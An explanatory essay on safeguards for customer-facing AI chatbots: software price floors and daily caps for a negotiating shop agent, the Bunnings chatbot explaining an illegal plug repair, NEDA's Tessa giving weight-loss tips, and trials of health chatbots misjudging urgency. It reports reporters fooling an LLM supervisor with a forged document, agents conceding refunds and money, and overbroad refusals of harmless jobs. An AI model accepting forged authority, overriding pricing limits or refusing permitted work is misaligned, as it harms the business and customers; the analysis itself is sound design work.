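A price floor is the lowest price at which the shop will sell. The checkout software has to enforce it, separately from the LLM. Seymour's 50% rule was an instruction from one LLM to another, and the Journal's reporters showed that an LLM supervisor would accept a forged document. A program that only compares the price with the recorded cost doesn't read customers' messages, so those messages can't affect the result.

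The floor has to account for everything the customer gets back. Suppose an item costs the shop $15 and the floor is $18. If the agent applies a 25% code to a $20 price, the checkout rejects the sale because the price falls to $15. But if the agent sells the item for $20 and later grants a $10 refund, the shop has kept only $10 for an item that cost $15. A check on the sale price alone would miss this. Claudius's shop tripled its refunds after discounts fell.

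The LLM might also offer a price that the checkout then rejects, and the company could owe the customer money, as Air Canada did. The pricing software should therefore issue every quote, and a filter should block any reply that offers a different price.

Approval limits are useful for large or unusual deals. For example, the shop could require an employee to approve any discount above 15% and any order above $500. The shop also needs a cap on the total, because customers can split a large order into small ones. If the software limits discounts, credits and refunds beyond what the shop owes to a total of $300 a day, the shop can't lose more than that on them, even if every customer knows a trick that works.

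A person should approve any new type of contract, whatever its value. The illegal onion contract was for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260, which is below many approval limits. Another copy of the same LLM is a poor substitute for a human reviewer because it is likely to make the same mistakes.

The simplest safeguard is to let the agent quote list prices but never change them. The company then loses some sales to people who would pay more than the item's cost but less than its list price. Most shops don't haggle, so they would lose little. If everyone can see the same list price, nobody pays more for bargaining badly, and a customer who is charged the wrong amount can prove it.

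An AI agent can reasonably sell at list prices without a person approving each sale. It can also negotiate alone over ordinary goods if software enforces a price floor and a daily cap, and unusual deals go to an employee. These limits mainly protect the company. Customers also need a price ceiling, set by a published list price that negotiation can lower but not raise. The ceiling will matter more as AI systems get better at estimating what each person would pay. It would rule out PrefBench's most profitable seller, which opens at more than twice the list price.

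## Bunnings: a shop assistant chatbot explains illegal electrical work

In 2025, a customer in Queensland, Australia, asked the chatbot of the hardware chain Bunnings how to replace the plug on an extension cord. The chatbot gave six steps, but the journalist Harry Booth reports that only a licensed electrician may legally do that job in Queensland.

Bunnings said it had immediately strengthened its safeguards so that the chatbot would refer any request about electrical, plumbing or other licensed work to a qualified tradesperson. It also put a notice with the same message above the chat box. A spokesperson added that any AI model carries a small risk of answering incorrectly, according to the news report archived in AI Incident Database's *Bunnings addresses ‘illegal advice’ from its AI chatbot* (2025). The report mentions no injury.

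### Why a plug needs an electrician

The Electrical Safety Act (Queensland Government, 2002) defines electrical work broadly enough to include replacing or repairing almost any electrical equipment. Anyone who does this work without a licence risks a fine of up to 400 penalty units. The state raises the dollar value of a unit from time to time. The Act exempts replacements that a person without electrical expertise can make safely, such as changing a fuse or a light bulb.

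The definition doesn't mention replacing the plug on an extension lead, so a reader could easily assume this is exempt, like changing a light bulb. Another exemption, for connecting equipment to the supply with a plug and socket, lets people plug in a kettle, but a careless reader could take it as permission to work on plugs. Queensland Government's *Don’t do your own electrical work* lists "replacing a plug on the end of an extension lead" as electrical work. A chatbot relying only on the Act could therefore have quoted the law accurately and still given the wrong answer.

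The state also warns that the danger may show only when something else goes wrong, or may develop over time. For example, a toaster with a metal case works normally on a lead whose earth wire is disconnected. But if a damaged wire inside the toaster touches the case, the earth wire can't carry the current away and make a fuse or circuit breaker cut the power, so the case can stay live until someone touches it. Loose connections are another danger. Product Safety Australia published a recall of an extension lead because the connections in its plug could come loose and cause overheating or fire.

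A customer who has rewired a plug badly may therefore see that the lead works and give the chatbot five stars. If the plug later starts a fire, the insurer may refuse the claim because the work was illegal.

### The sign next to the plug

Queensland shops already have to give the warning that the customer needed. According to WorkSafe Queensland's *Don't DIY warning signs*, businesses that sell certain electrical goods to the public must display a sign with them. The sign for a single product must read "MUST BE INSTALLED BY A LICENSED ELECTRICIAN". The rule covers plugs and the sockets on extension cords. Customers may legally buy a plug, but they need an electrician to fit it. Online shops must show the warning where customers can buy the item.

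The rule may also apply inside a chat window. In April 2026 Bunnings replaced its first chatbot with Buddy, which runs on Google's Gemini models and can put products in a customer's online cart. If Buddy shows a plug that the customer can buy from the chat, it seems the sign must appear there too. Bunnings could attach the sign to the product's record so that it appears wherever the plug does.

That would also cover customers who never ask for advice. Someone might ask only for a plug, a wire stripper and a small screwdriver, or upload a photo of a broken plug. Computer Weekly's *Bunnings shows off AI shopping agent at Google showcase* (2026) describes how Buddy can identify a broken part from a photo and find a replacement in the nearest store. A safeguard triggered by requests for instructions could miss both.

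### One question with several right answers

Bunnings has not explained publicly why its first chatbot got this wrong. The six steps may have been good instructions for replacing a plug, and they might have been lawful in New Zealand, where Bunnings also has stores. WorkSafe New Zealand's *Doing your own electrical work* lists fitting a plug to a flexible cord among the repairs that people may do at home. Unless they are registered electrical workers, tenants and landlords may not do electrical work in rented property, and employees may not do it at their workplace.

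The chatbot needed the customer's location to answer properly, and in New Zealand also whether they owned their home, but it gave the steps without finding out. Better grounding would probably have prevented several errors in earlier cases, but it is only a partial remedy here because a system can draw on an accurate guide that applies somewhere else. A more capable model is more likely to get Queensland's rule right, but it still needs the customer's location to determine whether that rule applies.

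The right answer can also depend on the product. Bunnings' recall notice *18m extension cord sold with Vax Bagged backpack vacuum cleaner* covers an orange cord, sold until March 2026, that can overheat and spark if the wires inside it break. The fault has injured people. If a New Zealand homeowner asks how to put a new plug on this cord, lawful and technically correct instructions would still be dangerous, because the homeowner should stop using it.

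A recall can also make correct advice wrong overnight. Bunnings' *Product recalls* lists a lighting kit, sold from 12 January to 16 February 2026, with live parts that could kill someone who touched them. Even a chatbot with accurate assembly instructions for the kit would have had to stop giving them the day the recall began. A chatbot therefore needs real-time access to the recall list, as it does to current prices.

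Staff on Bunnings' own Workshop forum handled the plug question better. In Avi7's discussion *Power Plug*, another customer answers that people aren't allowed to change a plug unless they have taken certain training courses. Eric, a Bunnings employee, adds that in Queensland "you'll still need a licensed electrician to replace your plug top". By naming the state, Eric corrected the answer for Queenslanders without misleading readers elsewhere.

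One good reply doesn't show how often staff get such questions right, and no other customers check what an employee says at a busy counter. But the company had access to the knowledge its chatbot lacked. According to Buddy's terms of use, its do-it-yourself guidance comes from Bunnings' website and the Workshop site, where Eric posted his reply.

Chatbots have left out the decisive fact in other safety advice too. Consumer Reports put household safety questions to five general-purpose chatbots in 2024, and its experts compared the answers with their own advice. KSAT's *Should you ask AI health questions?* (2024) gives three of the results:

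| Question | What the chatbot got wrong | What the experts advise |
|---|---|---|
| Where do carbon monoxide alarms go? | Google Gemini suggested putting one inside an attached garage. | Put it near the garage, because temperatures inside can damage the battery or sensor. |
| How do I filter PFAS, a group of long-lasting chemicals, from tap water? | Microsoft Copilot's answer implied that any carbon or reverse osmosis filter would do. | Look for a particular certification and a claim that the filter removes PFAS. |
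| Can children play with water beads? | Meta AI made only a passing reference to parental supervision. | No, because swallowed beads can block the bowel or airways. |

These chatbots are more than two years old, and newer ones probably do better, but the errors are still useful examples of what to test for. A parent could follow Meta AI's responsible-sounding remark about supervision and still let a child play with something that has killed other children.

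### A helpful team member, at the customer's sole risk

In its launch announcement, Bunnings describes Buddy as "a helpful team member online" that offers the "practical, expert advice" customers get from staff. In Buddy's terms of use, however, Bunnings states that the guidance "does not constitute advice" and that customers rely on it at their "sole risk". It also asks customers to check with professionals, consider their own skills, follow safety guidelines and wear protective equipment.

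A careful customer could put on gloves, unplug the cord, work slowly and still do an illegal repair. The notice that Bunnings added after the incident is better because it mentions electrical and plumbing work and appears next to the chat. But many people would take "licensed work" to mean rewiring a house, and would not connect it with a plug sold in the same store. Bunnings would do more good by putting the warning in the answer to the plug question and specifying that this job needs an electrician.

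Bunnings has good commercial reasons to keep expanding Buddy. Crozier reports in *Bunnings turns agentic focus to trade and commercial customers* that Buddy more than doubled online conversion, the share of visits that end in a purchase, and increased the size of orders by suggesting everything needed for a job. Some of the higher conversion may reflect who uses Buddy, because iTnews' *Bunnings to sell through Google AI Mode* points out that shoppers who use such tools tend to be further along in their research. In June, Bunnings planned to add Buddy to product pages and launch it in New Zealand later in the year. It also intends to let Buddy handle customers' first support queries.

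A retailer that makes money when its chatbot turns questions into projects has an incentive to let it treat a broken plug as a project too. Safety and sales don't conflict in the case of the plug, because Bunnings can sell the customer a new extension cord. The conflict is greater for a ceiling fan, because the prospect of paying an electrician may put the customer off buying the fan.

### Who pays if someone is hurt

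Australian consumer law applies to a chatbot's safety advice as well as its statements about refunds, according to Inside Retail, but that doesn't guarantee an injured customer any money.

Suppose the Queensland customer follows the six steps, and ten months later the plug overheats and causes $60,000 of damage to the kitchen. The customer did the work without a licence, so they could face a fine and their insurer may refuse to pay. To recover the money from Bunnings, they would probably have to show that the chatbot's answer was misleading and that it led to the damage. The missing warning is strong evidence that the answer was misleading, since shops must display the same warning next to the plug. Bunnings could argue that the answer didn't lead to the damage, because the customer would have changed the plug anyway or made a mistake that wasn't in the instructions.

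Bunnings would probably also rely on the "sole risk" clause. But it acknowledges in its terms that some guarantees under Australian consumer law apply to the assistant and cannot be excluded, so the clause is unlikely to settle the case.

The customer might also have no record of the advice. Under Buddy's terms, Bunnings deletes conversation logs after a base period of 30 days, although it keeps some other logs for longer. Moffatt won against Air Canada with a screenshot, but few people would screenshot instructions for changing a plug. Deleting most chats quickly makes sense because it protects privacy, but Bunnings could keep safety-related questions and answers for several years, since the harm may appear long after the first month. It could then also warn customers who were logged in if it discovered that an answer was dangerous.

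Safety law gives Bunnings a separate reason to be careful. The Electrical Safety Act requires a business to operate in an electrically safe way. A company that breaches this duty and so exposes someone to a risk of death or serious injury can be fined up to 15,000 penalty units, even if nobody is hurt. The company can't transfer the duty to anyone, including the supplier of its AI model. The duty may not cover advice, though. Its wording is broad, but the Act's examples concern the equipment a business uses and the work it carries out. A prosecutor would probably find it easier to prove that a sign was missing than that a chatbot's advice breached this duty.

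### Refusing, asking or using approved text

A company can stop a chatbot from improvising answers like the one about the plug by making it refuse the whole topic, ask where the customer is before answering, or reply with text that a qualified person has approved. The table shows how each method would work on its own.

| Question | Refuse electrical topics | Ask for the location, then answer | Use approved text |
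|---|---|---|---|
| How do I replace an extension cord's plug? (Queensland) | Safe, but the customer doesn't learn why | Explains that the job needs an electrician | Tells the customer to replace the cord or call an electrician |
| The same question from a homeowner in New Zealand | Refuses a lawful repair | Can explain the repair | Safe, but may discourage a lawful repair |
| How do I repair this cord? (New Zealand, recalled product) | Safe by luck | May explain a dangerous repair | Tells the customer to stop using it, if the text covers recalls |
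| How do I change a light bulb? (Queensland) | Refuses a harmless job | Asks an unnecessary question | Answers only if someone has written the text |

A chatbot can easily be set up to refuse all questions about electrical work, and Bunnings' promise to refer "any request for advice" related to electrical work comes close to this. Read literally, the promise means referring someone to an electrician to change a light bulb, which the Act expressly allows people to do themselves. WorkSafe Queensland also notes that some light fittings are designed for customers to install. A broad refusal is most dangerous when the customer is asking how to stay safe. Someone whose extension cord is hot and smells of burning needs to be told immediately to switch off the power.

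Customers who are refused an answer may also look for one online. O'Brien, a trade company, tells unlicensed people that attaching a new plug to a lead is illegal throughout Australia, but Randwick Electrical's *What Electrical Work Can You Do Yourself in NSW?* (2026) lists it among the jobs that householders in New South Wales may do. Neither is an official source, and a Queenslander who reads only the second may decide that the chatbot was overcautious.

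This gives some support to the argument that a shop should explain the job properly, since people who are going to do it anyway would at least have good instructions. Whether that reduces harm depends on how many extra people try because of the instructions. Suppose 1,000 customers ask about the plug. If the chatbot refuses, 200 do the job anyway using worse instructions, and 5% of them create a dangerous fault, which makes 10 faults. If the chatbot gives good instructions, only 2% of those who try create a dangerous fault, but 600 try, which makes 12. Good instructions would reduce the number of faults only if fewer than 500 people tried.

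A better refusal could lead to fewer faults than either. If the chatbot explains the law and the hidden danger and offers a new cord for $15, perhaps only 100 customers will still change the plug themselves, which at the same 5% rate means 5 faults. These numbers are invented, but a shop could get some idea of the real ones by checking whether customers buy a plug or a new cord after the chat.

Asking for the location takes the customer a few seconds, and the shop will often have a clue already, because Buddy checks prices and stock at local stores. The nearest store may be in the wrong state, since a customer may live across a state border from it or be asking on behalf of a parent elsewhere. The chatbot can name the place in its answer, as Eric did, so that the customer notices if it is wrong.

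Keeping the rules up to date is the larger job. A list of 40 common jobs for Australia's eight main states and territories and New Zealand would have 40 × 9 = 360 entries, even without separate entries for owners and tenants. Someone has to check them when the law changes. Even official pages can fall behind. Queensland's advice page still gives the maximum fine for unlicensed work as $40,000, based on a penalty unit of $100, although the state has since raised the unit's value.

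For the most dangerous questions, approved text is the best choice. The LLM still interprets the customer's question but doesn't write the answer. The Western Australian Government's *What you find may shock you* has wording that would suit damaged cords: "Don’t tape up or try to repair damaged electrical items yourself." Its advice is to replace the item or contact a licensed electrician. This is safe in both Queensland and New Zealand, so the chatbot can give this advice without the customer's location.

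The remaining risk is that the LLM fails to identify a question as being about electrical work. A customer may write "the end of my lead has melted" without mentioning a plug, a repair or electricity. The company can reduce this risk by using the approved text whenever the classification is uncertain, although some customers will then get unnecessary warnings.

### Handing the customer to a qualified person

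Handing a customer to a person helps only if that person knows more than the chatbot. A general customer service agent could read out the same six steps. A trained shop employee can pass on the licensing rule, as Eric did, but the customer eventually needs an electrician for a hard-wired light or a ceiling fan. Bunnings promises to refer people to a tradesperson, but the customer still has to find one and pay for the visit. That is reasonable for a ceiling fan, but for a cheap extension cord the visit would cost far more than a replacement, so a customer who gets no other suggestion has a strong reason to ignore the advice.

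Requiring an employee to approve every safety-related answer would be slow, and could be dangerous for the customer holding a hot cord on a Sunday night. It makes more sense to have a licensed electrician write or approve the answers in advance, and to send unusual cases to someone qualified. The company would then let the AI handle the conversation but withhold from it the decision about what advice is safe.

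The electrician should also test the chatbot before Bunnings launches it in a new place. Bunnings could ask Buddy the same 50 questions as a customer in each of the nine jurisdictions, including some about recalled products and some in vague everyday language. At three minutes each, checking the 450 answers would take 22.5 hours. At an assumed $120 an hour, this would cost $2,700 each time Bunnings changed the model or its instructions.

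## Tessa and a public trial: chatbots that answer health questions

Tessa was a chatbot meant to help prevent eating disorders. Experts originally wrote its answers in advance, a safeguard that would also have suited Bunnings' plug question. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US non-profit, promoted Tessa while closing its staffed helpline, then withdrew the chatbot because it was giving people tips on losing weight. In a large trial led by the University of Oxford, chatbots tested alone could name an illness almost every time, but the people who used them usually could not.

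### How Tessa changed

*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes the original Tessa as a rule-based programme for adult women at risk of developing an eating disorder. Tessa could only choose from a limited number of prewritten replies. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the team, said they designed it this way because AI wasn't ready for these users, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). Becker's Behavioral Health's *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down AI chatbot* reports that NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said a three-year randomised trial of Tessa had involved 700 women.

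Cass, the company that operated Tessa free of charge, changed the chatbot in 2022. Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, said an upgrade added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI, which let Tessa compose new replies. Rauws said NEDA's contract covered the change, but Thompson said that nobody had told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved it. Either way, the researchers' results no longer applied to the chatbot on NEDA's website.

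On 31 March 2023, Thompson told volunteers that NEDA would close its helpline after more than 20 years and "begin to pivot" towards automated help, including Tessa. She later said the two decisions were separate and that NEDA had never meant to suggest Tessa could offer the same human connection. Gizmodo reported that former staff claim NEDA fired them for trying to form a union.

In late May, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had lived with an eating disorder for years, asked Tessa how it supported people like her. It suggested "healthy eating habits". When she asked for details, it told her she could lose one to two pounds a week and should eat 500 to 1,000 calories a day less than she burned. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent NEDA screenshots. The Washington Times (2023) reports that Thompson said more than 2,500 people had used Tessa and NEDA had not seen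 such replies before.

Many adults could follow that advice safely, but it can make an eating disorder worse. Bunnings' chatbot needed to find out where its customer lived, but NEDA already knew that many of Tessa's users would be vulnerable to diet advice. Ordinary software that enforced a ban on calorie targets and weight-loss goals would probably have caught these replies.

Prewritten text had also caused problems. In October 2022, the head of another eating disorders association sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa told her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with fruit. Rauws said this came from the script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. A log of who approved each reply, and when, would have settled the dispute.

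A harmless sentence can also be the wrong reply. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* reports that a user told Tessa they hated their appearance and had no friends, and that Tessa answered, "Keep on recognising your great qualities!" An expert could have approved that sentence without expecting the software to use it in reply to such a message. A helpline therefore has to test whether its chatbot's replies fit what users write, as well as check the wording of the replies, and repeat the tests whenever a supplier changes the system.

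### The Oxford trial

Andrew Bean and colleagues published *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* in Nature Medicine in February 2026. They recruited 1,298 people in Britain and gave them medical scenarios written by doctors, according to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026). The ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to a brain haemorrhage. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what they would do next, such as seeing a doctor or calling an ambulance.

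Bean and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to use one of three LLMs: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group used whatever they normally would, which for most was a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the LLMs.

| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using LLMs | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
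| People using their usual sources | Over 40% for search users | No worse than people using LLMs |

The figure for search users comes from Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, which reports that their lead in identifying conditions was statistically significant.

A clinic that looked only at the 94.9% would badly overestimate how safe its chatbot was. The LLMs alone nearly always recognised the illness but chose the wrong action in more than four cases in ten. When people used the LLMs, the share of cases with the right action fell by a further 12 percentage points. The share in which the condition was named correctly fell by 60 points, but this matters less, because someone who goes to hospital with the wrong diagnosis in mind can still get the right treatment.

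### Where the right answer gets lost

The researchers examined about 30 of the conversations closely. Participants often didn't know which facts mattered and left some out, according to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026). The LLMs also mixed good suggestions with bad ones. Participants struggled to tell them apart, and some ignored a correct diagnosis.

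Two participants described the same brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o, both mentioning a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o told them to get medical help immediately. The other wrote of a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested it was a migraine and advised rest in a dark room. Following that advice could have been fatal. A nurse would have asked the second person whether the pain came on suddenly. ServiceBench's agents had a similar weakness, offering money before they knew what had happened.

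An invented example shows how these losses compound. Suppose 60% of users mention the decisive fact, the LLM suggests the right condition 95% of the time, and 60% of users pick it out from the other suggestions. If everyone else ends up with the wrong answer, the success rate is 0.60 × 0.95 × 0.60 = 34%. An LLM that always suggested the right condition would raise the rate only to 36%. If the LLM instead asked better questions, so that 90% of users supplied the decisive fact, the rate would rise to 51%. If it also gave one clear recommendation that 90% of users followed, the rate would reach 77%.

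A pharmacy or insurer should therefore test its chatbot with people who don't know the correct answer, and record what they decide to do. It can give each person a description of their symptoms in everyday language and let them choose what to type.

### Newer models and a disputed failure rate

The LLMs Bean tested date from 2024. Newer ones have more medical knowledge, but they have had mixed results in judging how urgently someone needs care. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 cases. The best chose the right level of care 74% of the time, and newer models were no better overall. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a more recent test on breathing problems, found that ChatGPT-5.5 gave an acceptable recommendation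 in 89% of cases. However, it underestimated the urgency of 4 in 50 high-risk cases, compared with 11 in 50 for Grok 4.1.

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for health questions. It underestimated 51.6% of clear emergencies and sent people to unnecessary care in 64.8% of cases they could have managed at home, according to *CARE-Bench* (2026). Advisory Board (2026) reports that OpenAI said the study didn't reflect normal use, in which people answer follow-up questions.

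OpenAI's argument has merit. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, explain that the 51.6% comes from 64 answers to variations on four cases. The test also banned clarifying questions and required single-letter answers. They gave the original versions of those four cases, in the same format, to six newer LLMs, which did not include ChatGPT Health. These LLMs underestimated the urgency in 17% of answers.

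But when the LLMs answered the same cases in prose, the rate rose to 50%. In every failure, the LLM recommended seeing someone the same day, which the judges scored as less urgent than going to the emergency department immediately. Many of the prose answers also told patients to seek emergency care if they had a particular symptom or reading. This advice is much safer than telling patients to rest, but it relies on them to check for that symptom or reading, and the Oxford participants often misjudged which facts mattered. The 51.6% is too fragile to use as a general failure rate, but a clinic can't assume that its chatbot's rate is low.

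### Trials in which AI did well

Google got better results from an LLM by changing only its instructions. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 802 US adults to either a plain chatbot or one that first collected the relevant facts, then explained what to expect and suggested questions for the doctor. Both chatbots ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

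Afterwards, 74% of the people who used the structured chatbot felt prepared for their appointment, compared with 57% of those who used the plain one. Doctors who didn't know the study's design rated 67% of the structured chatbot's completed conversations as comprehensive, compared with 51% of the plain one's. They rated both chatbots highly for safety. The extra questions didn't seem to drive people away, since about 42% of people didn't finish with each version. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) also reports interviews and other qualitative evidence showing that people value such questions even when they delay the answer.

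Patients' ratings in Google's study did not correlate significantly with the doctors' ratings, so a clinic can't use satisfaction scores to check whether its chatbot gives good medical information. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it shows the value of structure more than that of AI.

AMIE, a diagnostic chatbot from Google, has come closer to doing doctors' work. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), it interviewed 100 real patients before urgent appointments at a Boston clinic. Its list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. Evaluators rated its diagnoses and treatment plans about as good as the doctors' overall, without knowing which were which, although the doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective.

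A doctor watched every conversation and never had to stop one. But clinic staff had already excluded emergencies, and the doctor corrected any errors with the patient afterwards. These results support letting AI interview patients before a doctor sees them, though they are weaker evidence for letting it decide who needs a doctor.

Studies with actors playing patients have had mixed results on whether AI has overtaken doctors. In a small pilot for *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), the AI system AMIE scored 97.5% for reasoning and diagnosis on video, against 76.2% for the doctors, though software did the scoring. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), doctors matched or beat another AI system in every area across 120 consultations. Their lead was largest in empathy, checking that patients understood, and asking about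 medical history.

In the largest field experiment, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026, *Directional AI Advice*) randomly offered some patients at a Chinese hospital a chatbot before their appointments and tracked more than 10,000 visits. The offer reduced the share of patients who got a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and increased the share who had a test by 2.7 points, from 23%. There was no sign of worse health in the short term, but patients were less satisfied and less willing to follow their doctor's advice.

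The chatbot usually added warnings about medicines but recommended tests without reservation. Chen and colleagues attribute this to AI developers' fear of liability. A business could also introduce its own bias. An insurer's chatbot might discourage expensive tests, and a pharmacy's might encourage purchases. Each answer could look reasonable on its own, so the business would have to compare advice across many conversations to notice the bias.

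### People who have no doctor to ask

The strongest case for health chatbots is that many people can't reach a professional. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that China has 2.77 general practitioners per 10,000 people, compared with 12.8 in Western Europe. The researchers tested a chatbot with 2,113 people in China, 59% of them in rural areas. Participants rated it more useful than their usual care for understanding their health.

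Half of them also got short videos on how to use the chatbot, such as how to start a conversation. In the conversations that followed, this group showed a better understanding of their health needs than the other half, scoring 2.95 against 2.34. Teaching people how to talk to a chatbot can recover some of what the Oxford participants lost. Doctors were too scarce for the researchers to include a group that received ordinary care, so the trial doesn't show how much the chatbot improved on that care.

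*The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* describes a rule-based chatbot that offers a 30-minute session to people waiting for eating disorder treatment. Much like the original Tessa, it has a narrow task and doesn't replace a therapist.

For people without a doctor, the fair comparison is between using a chatbot and what they would do without one. Suppose 200 people write to a clinic that is closed for the weekend, and 10 of them need care before Monday. Without a chatbot, 5 of those 10 seek care. With one, 3 of the other 5 also go, but 1 person who would have gone stays home because of the chatbot's wrong answer, so 7 get care. The chatbot does more good than harm overall, although that one person is worse off.

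A clinic that replaces a staffed phone line with the chatbot has made things worse if the line would have got 9 of the 10 to care. NEDA's helpline served tens of thousands of people a year, so its closure created part of the gap in access. The Oxford trial also shows that a chatbot isn't necessarily better than having no professional, because the control group had no doctor either and did at least as well with search engines and their own judgement.

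### Lawsuits over ChatGPT's advice

Two men have sued OpenAI over health advice from ChatGPT. Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, alleges that ChatGPT repeatedly told him his dizziness wasn't serious and encouraged him to recover at home in a recliner. He says he then nearly died from blood clots in his lungs (Legal Newsline, *Pastor says ChatGPT medical advice nearly killed him*). David Rosenthal alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medicines and doses and reassured him when he went against his doctor. He says he was later in hospital with mental health problems (CBS News, *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice*).

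Whatever the courts decide, a clinic can guard against the pattern Winters describes by having its system alert a nurse when someone reports the same symptom for the third time in a month, even if each message sounds mild. Chen and colleagues note that California has also banned AI companies from implying that a chatbot provides care from a licensed professional. A pharmacy there therefore can't present its chatbot as a pharmacist.

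### What a health chatbot can do alone

| | The chatbot can do this alone | A qualified person should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | Say whether a prescription is ready, or quote approved instructions | Whether a customer can change a dose or combine medicines |
| Insurer | Explain what a policy covers, or find a clinic | Whether a treatment is medically necessary |
| Clinic | Collect a patient's history and help prepare questions | Whether a worrying symptom can wait |
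| Helpline | Give opening hours and approved information | How to support someone in distress |

*Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP), similarly describes chatbots as useful for explaining medical terms and preparing for appointments. In these tasks, a patient who leaves out a fact can still mention it to the doctor.

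A chatbot should be allowed to send someone to emergency care without waiting for approval, because a delay could be fatal, but not to tell someone with a worrying symptom that they can wait. But if it sends everyone to hospital to be safe, it will waste patients' time and crowd out people who need treatment. A nurse can review the cases in between. Suppose a clinic gets 1,000 messages a week and 100 of them describe new symptoms that aren't obvious emergencies. At five minutes each, a nurse could review those 100 in just over eight hours.

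Helplines need a stricter rule for people in danger. ChatGPT Health was less likely to refer people to the 988 crisis line when they described a specific plan to harm themselves, according to TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy*. A helpline should keep the crisis number on the screen throughout the chat and use separate software to alert staff to possible danger, so that neither the number nor the alert depends on the chatbot's reply. When no staff are available, the chatbot should connect the person to an open crisis line.

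As with serious complaints, the nurse or helpline worker should read the person's own messages, because a summary could shorten "worst headache ever" to "severe headache".
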